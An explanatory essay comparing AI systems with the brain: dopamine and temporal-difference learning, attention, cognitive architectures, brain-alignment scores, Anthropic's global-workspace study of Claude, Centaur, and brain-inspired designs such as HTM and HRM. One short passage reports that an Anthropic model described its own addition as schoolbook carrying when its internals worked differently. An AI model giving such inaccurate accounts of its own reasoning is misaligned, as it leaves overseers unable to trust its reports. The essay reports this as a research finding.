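Wolfram Schultz had recorded almost exactly this pattern in real monkeys. He was studying neurons that release dopamine, which many scientists then thought signalled pleasure. His monkeys got juice for touching a lever when a light came on. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice, which is strange if they signal pleasure, since the monkeys presumably still liked it. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual when it would have arrived, more than a second after the light.

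In 1996, Montague published the first paper explaining these recordings with temporal-difference learning, co-written with Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, journals rejected it seven times before one published it. Dayan and Montague then wrote the better-known 1997 paper with Schultz.

In this case the influence ran from computing to neuroscience. Sutton and Barto didn't derive their algorithm from dopamine neurons, and engineers didn't need Schultz's recordings to know that it worked, because by the mid-1990s a program that used it was playing backgammon at an expert level. Hassabis and colleagues argue that finding a known algorithm in the brain is still useful, because it suggests that the algorithm could be part of a general intelligence and is worth more effort. That is reasonable, although engineers already had good reason to keep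 working on this one.

The match is also imperfect. Dopamine neurons respond briefly to new things that have nothing to do with reward. The explanation requires the brain to track how long ago the light came on, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how it does this. Some neuroscientists have since argued that dopamine helps animals learn what causes a reward, rather than how much reward to expect.

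Hassabis and colleagues say AI owes reinforcement learning to neuroscience, but that claim depends partly on a definition of neuroscience that includes psychology. The psychologists whose work led to temporal-difference learning mostly observed animal behavior, which didn't require knowing about neurons. Some recent methods for training language models have also dropped the learned prediction V. Instead, they have the model answer the same question several times and reward the answers that score above average.

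### Attention

Language models are built on a design called the transformer, whose main operation comes from a translation program that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published in 2014. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into a fixed number of values and wrote the translation from those, so long sentences lost detail. The 2014 network could look back at the original sentence as it wrote each new word. It gave every original word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and used the weighted average to choose the next word of the translation.

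Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* collects the inventors' recollections. Bahdanau got the idea partly from translation exercises at school, where his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. He called the design RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" late in the writing. Bengio says they knew of earlier networks that processed one part of an image at a time, and he mentions older work in neuroscience and cognitive science. But he says his own insight came from thinking about how people translate. Bahdanau says earlier cognitive science papers didn't influence the idea. Turing Post nevertheless concludes that neuroscience and cognitive science inspired it, which goes further than either man's account.

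In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer, which relies throughout on attention, a mechanism that lets each word in a text draw on the others. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that transformer attention draws on the cortical principle that a brain must direct its limited processing towards whatever is relevant. But a standard transformer doesn't save any processing this way. For a text of 1,000 words, it may make up to a million comparisons between pairs of words in every layer. The attention weights determine how much each word affects the result, but the model must process every word to calculate them.

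In a 2023 paper, Zador and colleagues say only that the brain "loosely inspired" attention in neural networks, which is more accurate. Neuroscience seems to have given researchers a good name for the transformer's attention mechanism, and perhaps some encouragement. Bahdanau believes someone would have invented attention anyway once graphics chips were fast enough.

### Soar, ACT-R and Spaun

Other researchers tried to copy the overall organisation of the human mind. The best-known attempts from psychology are Soar and ACT-R, both cognitive architectures developed largely at Carnegie Mellon University.

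John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar in the early 1980s. Soar stores skills as if-then rules. When several rules apply, it compares the actions they suggest and chooses one. If it has no basis for choosing, it treats the choice as a new problem, solves it and saves the answer as another rule, so it won't get stuck on the same choice again. In a 1997 American military exercise, a Soar program with more than 5,000 rules flew hundreds of simulated aircraft missions over two days.

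John Anderson's ACT-R also uses rules, which fire one at a time, about every 50 milliseconds. It has a separate memory for facts, and how easily it can recall a fact depends on how recently and how often it has used it. In a common version, each fact has an activation of

B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

where each t is the number of seconds since one use of the fact. A fact last used 100 seconds ago, and never before that, has an activation of ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If ACT-R also used it 4 seconds ago, the activation rises to ln(0.6), or about −0.5, and recall becomes faster and more reliable. Psychologists have used ACT-R to predict how long people take to do mental arithmetic and what mistakes they make. Anderson's group also used it to build a program that teaches algebra by following each student's reasoning, and many American schools adopted it.

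Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, came closer to copying the brain. It has 2.5 million simulated neurons that communicate in spikes, arranged in groups that resemble brain regions such as the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. It takes images of digits as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It could do eight tasks, including copying a digit in the same handwriting, remembering a list, counting, and working out the next item in a sequence, and it could switch between tasks without anyone changing the program. Simulating one second took about two and a half hours.

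None of the three became the main line of AI, mostly because people had to put so much into them by hand. Soar's programmers had to turn what they learned from experienced pilots into rules. Eliasmith's group designed Spaun to do its eight tasks, and it couldn't learn another by reading about it. On a faster computer, these systems would have run faster but wouldn't have learned much more. Developers of language models, by contrast, could use extra computing power to train a bigger model on more text.

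The psychologists also had a different goal, which was to model how people think. A version of ACT-R that never forgot anything would be a less accurate model of a person, even though it might be a better assistant.

Some of the design of Soar and other cognitive architectures has reappeared in AI agents built from language models. Developers often add to the model a store of past events, a store of facts and a loop that chooses the next action. In 2023 a group at Princeton used these architectures as a guide to organising the added parts. The language model provides the broad knowledge that Soar's programmers had to write themselves.

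### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge and ways of thinking into their programs. He says that this helps at first but later holds progress back, and that general methods that can use more computing power work better in the end. He names two such methods, search and learning.

He has four main examples. In chess, massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and outperformed attempts to give programs a human understanding of the game. Search also won out in Go about twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples replaced programs that looked for features chosen by researchers.

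Hassabis and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion two years earlier. They argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an AI system would have human-level intelligence, so it makes sense to study the brain, the only design known to work. They want to learn its algorithms and overall organisation rather than copy every cell, and they concede that neuroscience has rarely given AI a complete solution, as opposed to a good question or a first lead.

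Some of their examples are weaker than they look. They say that theories of memory in the brain directly inspired experience replay, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again later. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin introduced it in 1992 as a way to learn more from limited experience, three years before the main theory they cite. They also credit the randomness of real neurons for dropout, which switches off random units during training, but its inventors wrote in 2014 that one motivation was a theory about why sexual reproduction evolved.

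Sutton's examples are also weaker evidence against neuroscience than they first appear. His target is "how we think we think", meaning our own ideas about how we play chess or recognise a chair. A learning rule discovered in the cortex could be the kind of general method he recommends. His best-known contribution, temporal-difference learning, came partly from research on animals. The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can expect more from studying brains or from using bigger computers.

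In 2023, Zador and 26 co-authors, including LeCun and Bengio, who both helped create modern AI, argued for studying the brain to advance AI. They argue that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent. If so, most of the work towards general AI lies in matching animals, and the remaining step to human intelligence is fairly small. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave just like the real one. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam.

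Since then, AI has mostly developed in the opposite order, and it evidently didn't need an animal's physical skills before it could handle abstract thought. Zador and colleagues acknowledge in a 2026 paper that language models can pass professional exams, write working software and solve open problems in mathematics, while no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Scaling has also helped with problems that neuroscience was supposed to solve. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues listed learning from a handful of examples as an area where AI needed ideas from the brain. Three years later OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, mainly because OpenAI had trained a much larger language model on much more text. This is good evidence for Sutton's view, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so they contain a great deal of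 human knowledge, even though nobody programmed it in as rules. In a 2025 interview Sutton criticised them for this and said AI should learn from its own experience instead.

In their 2026 paper, Zador and colleagues list three problems that remain: AI is bad at dealing with the physical world, most systems stop learning once their training ends, and training them takes too much energy and data. By the 2023 paper's estimate, training GPT-3 used over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because millions of people can use one trained model.

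These weaknesses are real, but they don't show that neuroscience will fix them. The 2023 paper concedes that when AI researchers do use neuroscience, the findings are often decades old, and that the two fields exchange ideas far less than they once did. It attributes this to a shortage of people trained in both. Sutton's essay suggests a simpler explanation, that AI researchers found methods that worked better.

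Robotics may be the best test of who is right. Developers could train language models on text from the internet, but they have no comparable data on physical sensations, such as how it feels to crack an egg. Convolutional networks had the greatest advantage when training images were scarce, so structure borrowed from animals may help robots more than chatbots, at least until someone collects enough data.

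## Do AI systems built without copying the brain come to resemble it?

Designers of today's AI systems took only a few ideas from the brain, but training could still have made the systems resemble it. A monkey and a neural network that both have to tell chairs from tables, at any angle and in any light, face the same problem. That problem may have only a few good solutions, in which case the two could arrive at similar ones, just as octopuses and humans separately evolved similar eyes.

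### How researchers score the likeness

To test this, researchers show the same pictures or sentences to an animal or person and to a network, and record the activity inside each. Then they look for a formula that predicts the brain's activity from the network's. The formula is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each unit's activity by a fixed weight and adds the results. Researchers choose the weights using some of the pictures or sentences and test the formula on the rest.

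Suppose a network has two units, A and B. One picture activates A at a strength of 1 and leaves B silent, and a monkey's neuron responds to it with 4 spikes. Another picture activates only B, also at 1, and the neuron fires 3 times. The formula that fits both is

predicted spikes = 4A + 3B

The researchers then try four new pictures.

| New picture | A | B | Predicted spikes | Actual spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
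| Chair | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Boat | 0 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Car | 2 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Face | 1 | 3 | 13 | 13 |

The correlation between the predicted and actual numbers is 0.8, where 0 means no relation and 1 is the highest possible. Real neurons respond a little differently each time to the same picture, so no model could reach 1. If this noise limits even a perfect model to 0.9, the network's score is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 89%. The average of these scores over many neurons is a brain alignment score, which is unrelated to whether an AI system is aligned with human values. Some researchers square the correlation, which gives the share of the neuron's variation that the model explains.

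A high score is evidence that the network contains information related to whatever drives the neurons, in a form that a simple formula can extract. It doesn't mean that any one unit behaves like any one neuron, because the formula can freely mix a real network's thousands of units. The score also compares only the states of the two systems, not whether they get from one state to the next by the same rule, which Sandberg and Bostrom require of an emulation. A network might score well because it computes what the brain computes, or because it tracks something else that happens to vary at the same time.

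### Better at pictures, less like a monkey

The first strong evidence of convergence came from vision. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of animals, boats, faces and other things against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers also gave the images to nearly 6,000 small neural networks. The networks that were better at sorting the objects into categories were also better at predicting the neurons' responses. Some networks tuned only to sort the objects predicted the responses as well as networks tuned to predict them.

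They then built a larger network that could recognise the objects about as well as people can. Without any training on brain data, it accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Perfect information about every object's category did not predict the responses as well, so the network must have had more in common with the monkeys than giving the right answers.

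But all of these networks used a convolutional design, which was derived from the visual cortex. The experiment is good evidence that training can make a partly brain-like design more brain-like, but weaker evidence that it would do the same for any design.

For several years, more accurate networks got higher scores, but then the trend reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the worse it tended to be at predicting the neurons' activity. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, in many positions, but the same pattern appeared in three public sets of recordings.

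*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet were the best at predicting neurons' activity. They explained about half of its variation, hardly more than networks from 2014 did, and more accurate networks explained less. A 2023 network that beats people on ImageNet predicted the activity no better than a small one from 2019.

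To find out why, the team had people play an online game in which they marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise it. The most accurate networks relied on different parts, including backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. A watermark can help predict how someone labelled an internet photograph, but it doesn't help a monkey recognise objects. The decline may therefore result partly from training for ImageNet, and other training might not cause it.

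The team also reversed this by training networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons better than any others in the 2023 study, without losing accuracy. Networks with much the same design can therefore differ in how closely they resemble a visual system, depending on how people train them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that anything that sees well enough must see as we do.

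### Grid cells and the modellers' choices

A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever a rat reaches one of many evenly spaced points that form a triangular grid across the floor. These cells probably help the rat keep track of where it is. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, trained a network to work out its position from its speed and direction alone. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, although nobody had programmed any grids. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, got similar patterns in other networks "under a proper setting of training parameters".

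Researchers have disputed how much depends on those settings. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of such networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the researchers represented the network's position during training. They used simulated place cells, modeled on neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Grids appeared reliably only when each simulated cell was excited at its location and inhibited in a ring around it, a pattern Schaeffer's team said real place cells don't have. The spacing of the grid also depended on sizes the researchers had chosen.

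Other modellers replied that a mathematical theory predicts which settings produce grids, and that Schaeffer's team had mostly tried settings where the theory predicts none. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, lists this reply, the response to it, and a later paper in which Schaeffer and others produced grids of several sizes at once by designing a different training goal.

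Grids are evidently one good way for a network to represent space. But if most networks can track their position without them, the task alone doesn't force a network to represent space as a rat's brain does. Banino's result looked like convergence partly because it didn't show how many other reasonable networks would have learned the task without grids.

### What the language scores measured

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 language models against brain recordings of people reading or listening to passages, single sentences and stories. The best model, OpenAI's GPT2-XL, got close to 100% of the highest possible score on the passages and sentences, and 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system is also built for prediction.

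A model that scores 100% would still explain only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. Recordings of human brains are noisy, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only 0.32 for the passages, which gives about 0.1 when squared.

A more serious problem is that the team often tested the formula on sentences from the same passages as those they had fitted it to. Recordings made close together tend to be similar for reasons unrelated to the words, such as the participant getting tired. A formula could therefore do well on a sentence about bees just because it had been fitted to three others from the same passage.

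*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) measured how much this mattered. The team made a baseline that contains no language. It gives similar numbers to sentences close together and unrelated numbers to different passages. With the data divided as in 2021, it matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three sets of recordings. It also accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over half in the sentences and nearly all in the stories. Idan Blank, one of the critics, also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

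When the critics tested on whole passages that hadn't been used to fit the formula, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above it. Models of GPT2-XL's type no longer did consistently better than other designs. The critics could also fully explain the surprisingly good scores of untrained models by simple facts such as a word's position and how quickly the words arrived. Models that take context into account still predicted brain activity better than fixed lists of word meanings.

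The conclusion about prediction is doubtful for another reason. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, by Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth, points out that a language model's middle layers usually match the brain best. If the brain and the model were alike because both predict the next word, the best match should be the last layers, which make the prediction. The paper suggests that the middle layers match better because they capture more of the structure of language, which would be useful for many tasks besides prediction.

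### One representation of the world?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a much broader claim, that all sufficiently capable networks are converging on the same representation of the world, which they named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" both come from the same world, so a model of pictures and a model of text should eventually organise things in the same way. They expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, bigger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

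In rough outline, Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly and the ten whose captions a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of the two lists that match. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared pictures out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

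Later work has weakened the trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with this kind of nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds, and according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their results suggest that some of the apparent agreement may come from the growing number of possible chance correlations. The same paper raises a philosophical problem. If every cow in a set of pictures stands on grass, a model that detects cows and one that detects grass would group the pictures identically, so their agreement wouldn't show that they represent the same thing. The networks that relied on backgrounds and watermarks suggest that this is also a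 practical problem.

Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly, and they mention that researchers' preferences, and not only a shared reality, could cause convergence. AI researchers often want their systems to reason like people, so they may keep choosing designs that do, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Even full convergence would be a limited kind of likeness, because two people can agree that a wolf is more like a dog than like a table and still think about wolves very differently.

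### A workspace nobody designed

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a different kind of resemblance, in how a model uses information internally. They started from global workspace theory, according to which most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes that we aren't aware of, such as keeping our balance. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that these processes can read. We can talk about this information, keep it in mind and reason with it.

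Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word Claude can produce, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes Claude more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average across a thousand texts. The patterns active at a given moment amount to a short list of words Claude is ready to use, whether or not it uses them. They call this part of Claude's activity the J-space.

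When researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. They also replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in the J-space with the one for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. When asked, Claude said the passage was in French and gave the word for "hello" as "Bonjour", but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space altogether left Claude fluent but much worse at reasoning in several steps.

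Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark, but list several differences:

- Brain activity can keep itself going by circulating in loops. Claude's activity passes through its layers in one direction for each word, and the only loop is that it reads what it has already written.
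- In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. Claude shows some signs of this, but the evidence is incomplete.
- The J-space holds about 25 words at a time, which seem to amount to about six separate ideas. People can usually hold three or four.
- The brain's workspace probably depends on specialised cells with long fibres, while the J-space uses the same units as everything else.

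Gurnee and colleagues agree that the resemblance is mostly in function, and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. They selected the patterns only for being reportable, then found that the same patterns had the other properties. This is more convincing than if they had searched for patterns with all the properties at once. However, the study is by a company on its own model, and other groups have had little time to check it.

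If the resemblance holds up, there are two plausible explanations. A shared workspace may be a good way to organise reasoning, so evolution and training both arrived at it. Or Claude may have developed one by learning to predict the writing of people who have one. People often write about what is on their minds, and the researchers defined the J-space in terms of words.

### Learning from what people write

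A language model could pick up human habits this way without sharing any of the mechanisms that cause them in people. One experiment compared people's guesses at the next word of a text with GPT-2's. *A systematic evaluation of Dutch large language models’ surprisal estimates* reports a correlation of 0.79, and that people and the model had the same top guess half the time. Yet GPT-2 can compare words across a stretch of text far too long for anyone to hold in working memory.

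The best test of how far this kind of likeness goes is Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. Their paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, argues that psychology needs a unified model of the mind, because existing models each cover a single ability, such as choosing between gambles. They built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. Centaur predicts the person's next choice from the instructions and everything the person has done so far.

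Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. It still predicted choices well when the story around a task or some of its rules changed. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans better than Llama's did.

Critics soon found behaviour in Centaur that was not at all human. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits, when most people manage about seven. Other researchers had it complete whole experiments by itself, instead of predicting each choice from a real person's record, and its behaviour drifted away from people's. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A. Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given in the original experiments, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the data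 and wasn't following the instructions.

Centaur may still be useful for predicting behaviour, which was one of its aims. But it shows human limits only where it has learned them from its training data, whereas people forget digits because of how their memory works. Centaur is much like the imagined model trained on one person's diary, except that its data came from 60,000 people.

Systems that never learn from people are a cleaner test of convergence. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In 2022 a team that included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reported that AlphaZero's network had developed many human chess concepts, such as king safety. It can't have copied these from anyone, so some likeness comes from the problem itself. Chess players have also found many of its moves strange, and have learned from them.

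### How models and people learn

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as much language. Children also see, touch and ask questions, so the gap in total information is smaller, but they clearly need far less text.

Human brains also need far less energy. By Meta's figures, training the version of Llama that Centaur is built on took up to 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, several times as much as GPT-3 needed. But comparing that with a single brain leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn from so little.

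People keep learning all their lives, while a standard language model stops when its training ends. It can use what it reads during a conversation, but its weights don't change, and afterwards it keeps nothing unless it has a separate store of notes. It is more like Henry Molaison after his operation than like a healthy person. Zador and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to interpret medical images at one hospital. At another hospital with different scanners and patients, it makes more mistakes and can't correct itself, whereas a doctor who moved there would adapt. Developers can retrain a model on new material, but this tends to make it worse at what it learned before.

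People and networks often make different mistakes, too. A person may easily recognise a small piece of a picture but have no idea what it is once a few more pixels disappear. Linsley and colleagues note that early image networks didn't show this sudden failure. Zador and colleagues point out that people who have never done plumbing know they can't do it, while a language model may confidently explain a repair with almost no basis for its answer.

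Some of the mistakes AI systems make do look human. In 2025 Anthropic researchers examined how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with experiments in which people confidently give false reasons for their own choices. But the model could have got its explanation from a textbook, whereas people in those experiments make up their own.

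## Could a design based on the brain overtake language models?

Language models are improving so fast that the case for replacing them should be rechecked every few months. In early October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #189*, puts the average budget at three hours of computing per problem. About a month earlier, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Mathematicians will need time to check this work, and the Millennium Prize rules require two years of scrutiny after publication.

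The economist Noah Smith quotes Patel in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, which also summarises the evidence on AI doing AI research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI caused most of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, perhaps 80%. The technology writer Ramez Naam replies that, in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short stretches of research.

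Language models can solve extremely hard problems that take hours or days, so a brain-based design that was only good at puzzles would add little. People disagree about how well language models handle longer projects.

### What might be missing

Advocates of brain-based designs point out that the brain learns from few examples, never stops learning, and runs on about 20 watts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, but its cars still occasionally drive in circles for no obvious reason. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo has had over 100,000 times as much practice on real roads. This comparison exaggerates the difference,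 because a learner driver has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, and Waymo has to be safe in far more situations than one teenager meets.

Language models can also learn from much less text than companies usually give them. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, roughly a childhood's worth. The first winner did better on the contest's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. It was still a transformer, though a modified one. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by giving their models simple text first, but this mostly didn't help.

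Developers mostly deal with the lack of continual learning by having the model keep notes. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing the model's context, the text it can see at once. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that note-keeping will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at picking out the notes that matter. When its author left a note about an apple, Anthropic's Claude ignored it, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

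The Astera Institute is paying for a more radical solution. Jed McCaleb, who made his money in cryptocurrency, co-founded it in 2020. In December 2025 Astera (2025) announced that it would spend more than $600 million over ten years on a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao. She is best known for work on how monkeys recognise faces. In 2017 she and Le Chang used the activity of about 200 neurons to reconstruct the faces that monkeys were looking at.

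Tsao's programme is based on the hypothesis that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as people build sentences from words and grammar. Her team will first record large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things. The team will then try to write its own patterns of activity into the brain, to test whether this can create or change what the brain represents. If the team has the rules right, it should be able to predict the result.

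In February 2026 Astera hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead its work on artificial general intelligence. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits over $1 billion to this work over the coming decade. It isn't clear whether that includes Tsao's $600 million. George's team wants to build systems that keep adapting as the world changes, work out which of many past actions earned a reward, and plan far ahead. According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, it will measure its progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI. This is a sensible test, although the institute may have to keep finding new tasks.

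Some other funding is going to designs that resemble the brain more loosely. Yann LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs to build systems that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, instead of every word or pixel. Such a system could predict the results of several actions before choosing one. Transformer reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2, an early version of the idea, let a robot move objects it had never seen.

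### What Hawkins and George took from the cortex

George has been trying to turn the cortex into software for over twenty years. In 2005 he helped found the company Numenta with Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer. Their design, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, was a stack of nearly identical units, because the cortex looks much the same everywhere. Each unit learned which patterns tended to follow one another, grouped them as views of the same thing, and passed the result to the unit above. If someone turned a cup, for example, the software learned that the different views belonged to one object because they appeared in quick succession.

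After George left in 2010, Hawkins's team based a new version on a detail of real neurons. A cortical neuron has thousands of synapses, and most are too far from the cell body to make it fire, but when several neighbouring ones are active together, they bring the cell closer to firing. Hawkins and his colleague Subutai Ahmad proposed in 2016 that this is how a neuron predicts its next input. If the input then arrives, the prepared neuron fires slightly before its neighbours and silences them.

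A typical simulated network has 2,048 columns of 32 neurons, and each input activates about 40 columns. Suppose the network hears the note G in two songs. The same 40 columns respond both times, but the earlier notes of each song have prepared different neurons within those columns. The network can therefore tell which song it is hearing and predict the next note. With one of 32 neurons active in each of 40 columns, it has

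32⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁰

possible ways to represent the same G. It learns by adjusting connections whenever a prediction succeeds or fails, without backpropagation and without a separate training period.

Numenta tested this by having its network predict the number of taxi passengers in New York two and a half hours ahead, using records of past demand. The network was about as accurate as the best ordinary neural networks of the time. When the team altered the data so that demand fell by 20% on weekday mornings and rose by 20% on weekday nights, its network adjusted faster than the others.

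Hawkins later proposed that each column of the cortex learns whole objects. In his theory, a column uses something like grid cells to track where on an object its input comes from, and the columns then vote on what the object is. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has built a system called Monty on this principle. Monty learns an object by moving a simulated sensor over it. In 2025 the team reported that Monty could learn 77 household objects one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, which is hard for ordinary neural networks. So far Monty does little more than recognise objects and work out which way they are turned.

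George, meanwhile, founded a company called Vicarious, whose best-known program broke CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from machines. His team described its design in *Science* in 2017. It took three ideas from the visual cortex:

- It handled an object's outline separately from its surface, so it could recognise an A in any colour or texture.
- Neighbouring units influenced each other, which kept outlines continuous.
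- Signals also ran downwards, so a guess that one letter was an A could change how the program interpreted the edges around it. This helped it separate overlapping letters.

The program solved 66.6% of the puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA. An ordinary convolutional network solved 89.9%, but it needed 2.3 million training images, about 50,000 times as many as George's program. When the researchers put 15% more space between the letters, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 38%, and with 25% more space it fell to 7%. The extra space made the puzzles easier for George's program, as one would expect if it had learned what letters look like.

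He has since worked on a model of the hippocampus, the part of the brain that helps animals find their way and remember events. The model reuses the idea of representing one input in several ways. For example, it can represent two identical-looking corridors differently, which lets it learn that they lead to different places.

These designs show the advantages that brain-based AI is supposed to have. But each result concerns a narrow task, and nobody has turned any of the designs into a system with broad abilities. Nobody has given them anything like a language model's computing power, so it is hard to know how well they would scale. By the reasoning of *The Bitter Lesson*, how well they scale matters most. Vicarious had backing from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos but didn't find a general learning algorithm in twelve years.

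### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The part of a brain-based system that came from the brain may not be the reason it scores well. Researchers have checked this unusually carefully for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore start-up Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025.

HRM has 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more. It attracted attention mostly for its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on the public puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger language model. It also learned to solve very hard sudokus and mazes from about 1,000 examples of each, while the language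 models that Wang's team tested solved none.

Wang and colleagues explained these results by comparing HRM to the brain, where some regions work faster than others. HRM has two modules that repeatedly update their own activity. The fast one takes several steps, the slow one uses the result to take one, and the fast one starts again from there. The team likened these speeds to the brain's slow theta waves and fast gamma waves. They also found that the slow module used about three times as many independent patterns of activity as the fast one, and compared this with a similar difference between higher and lower areas of a mouse's cortex.

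Two less prominent features turned out to matter more. First, after the modules finish, HRM produces an answer, then feeds its internal state back in and tries again, up to 16 times. In training, it gets a correction after each try. Second, HRM learns by tracing an error back through only the last step of each module, rather than through every step as ordinary backpropagation would. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues also argued that it is more plausible for a brain.

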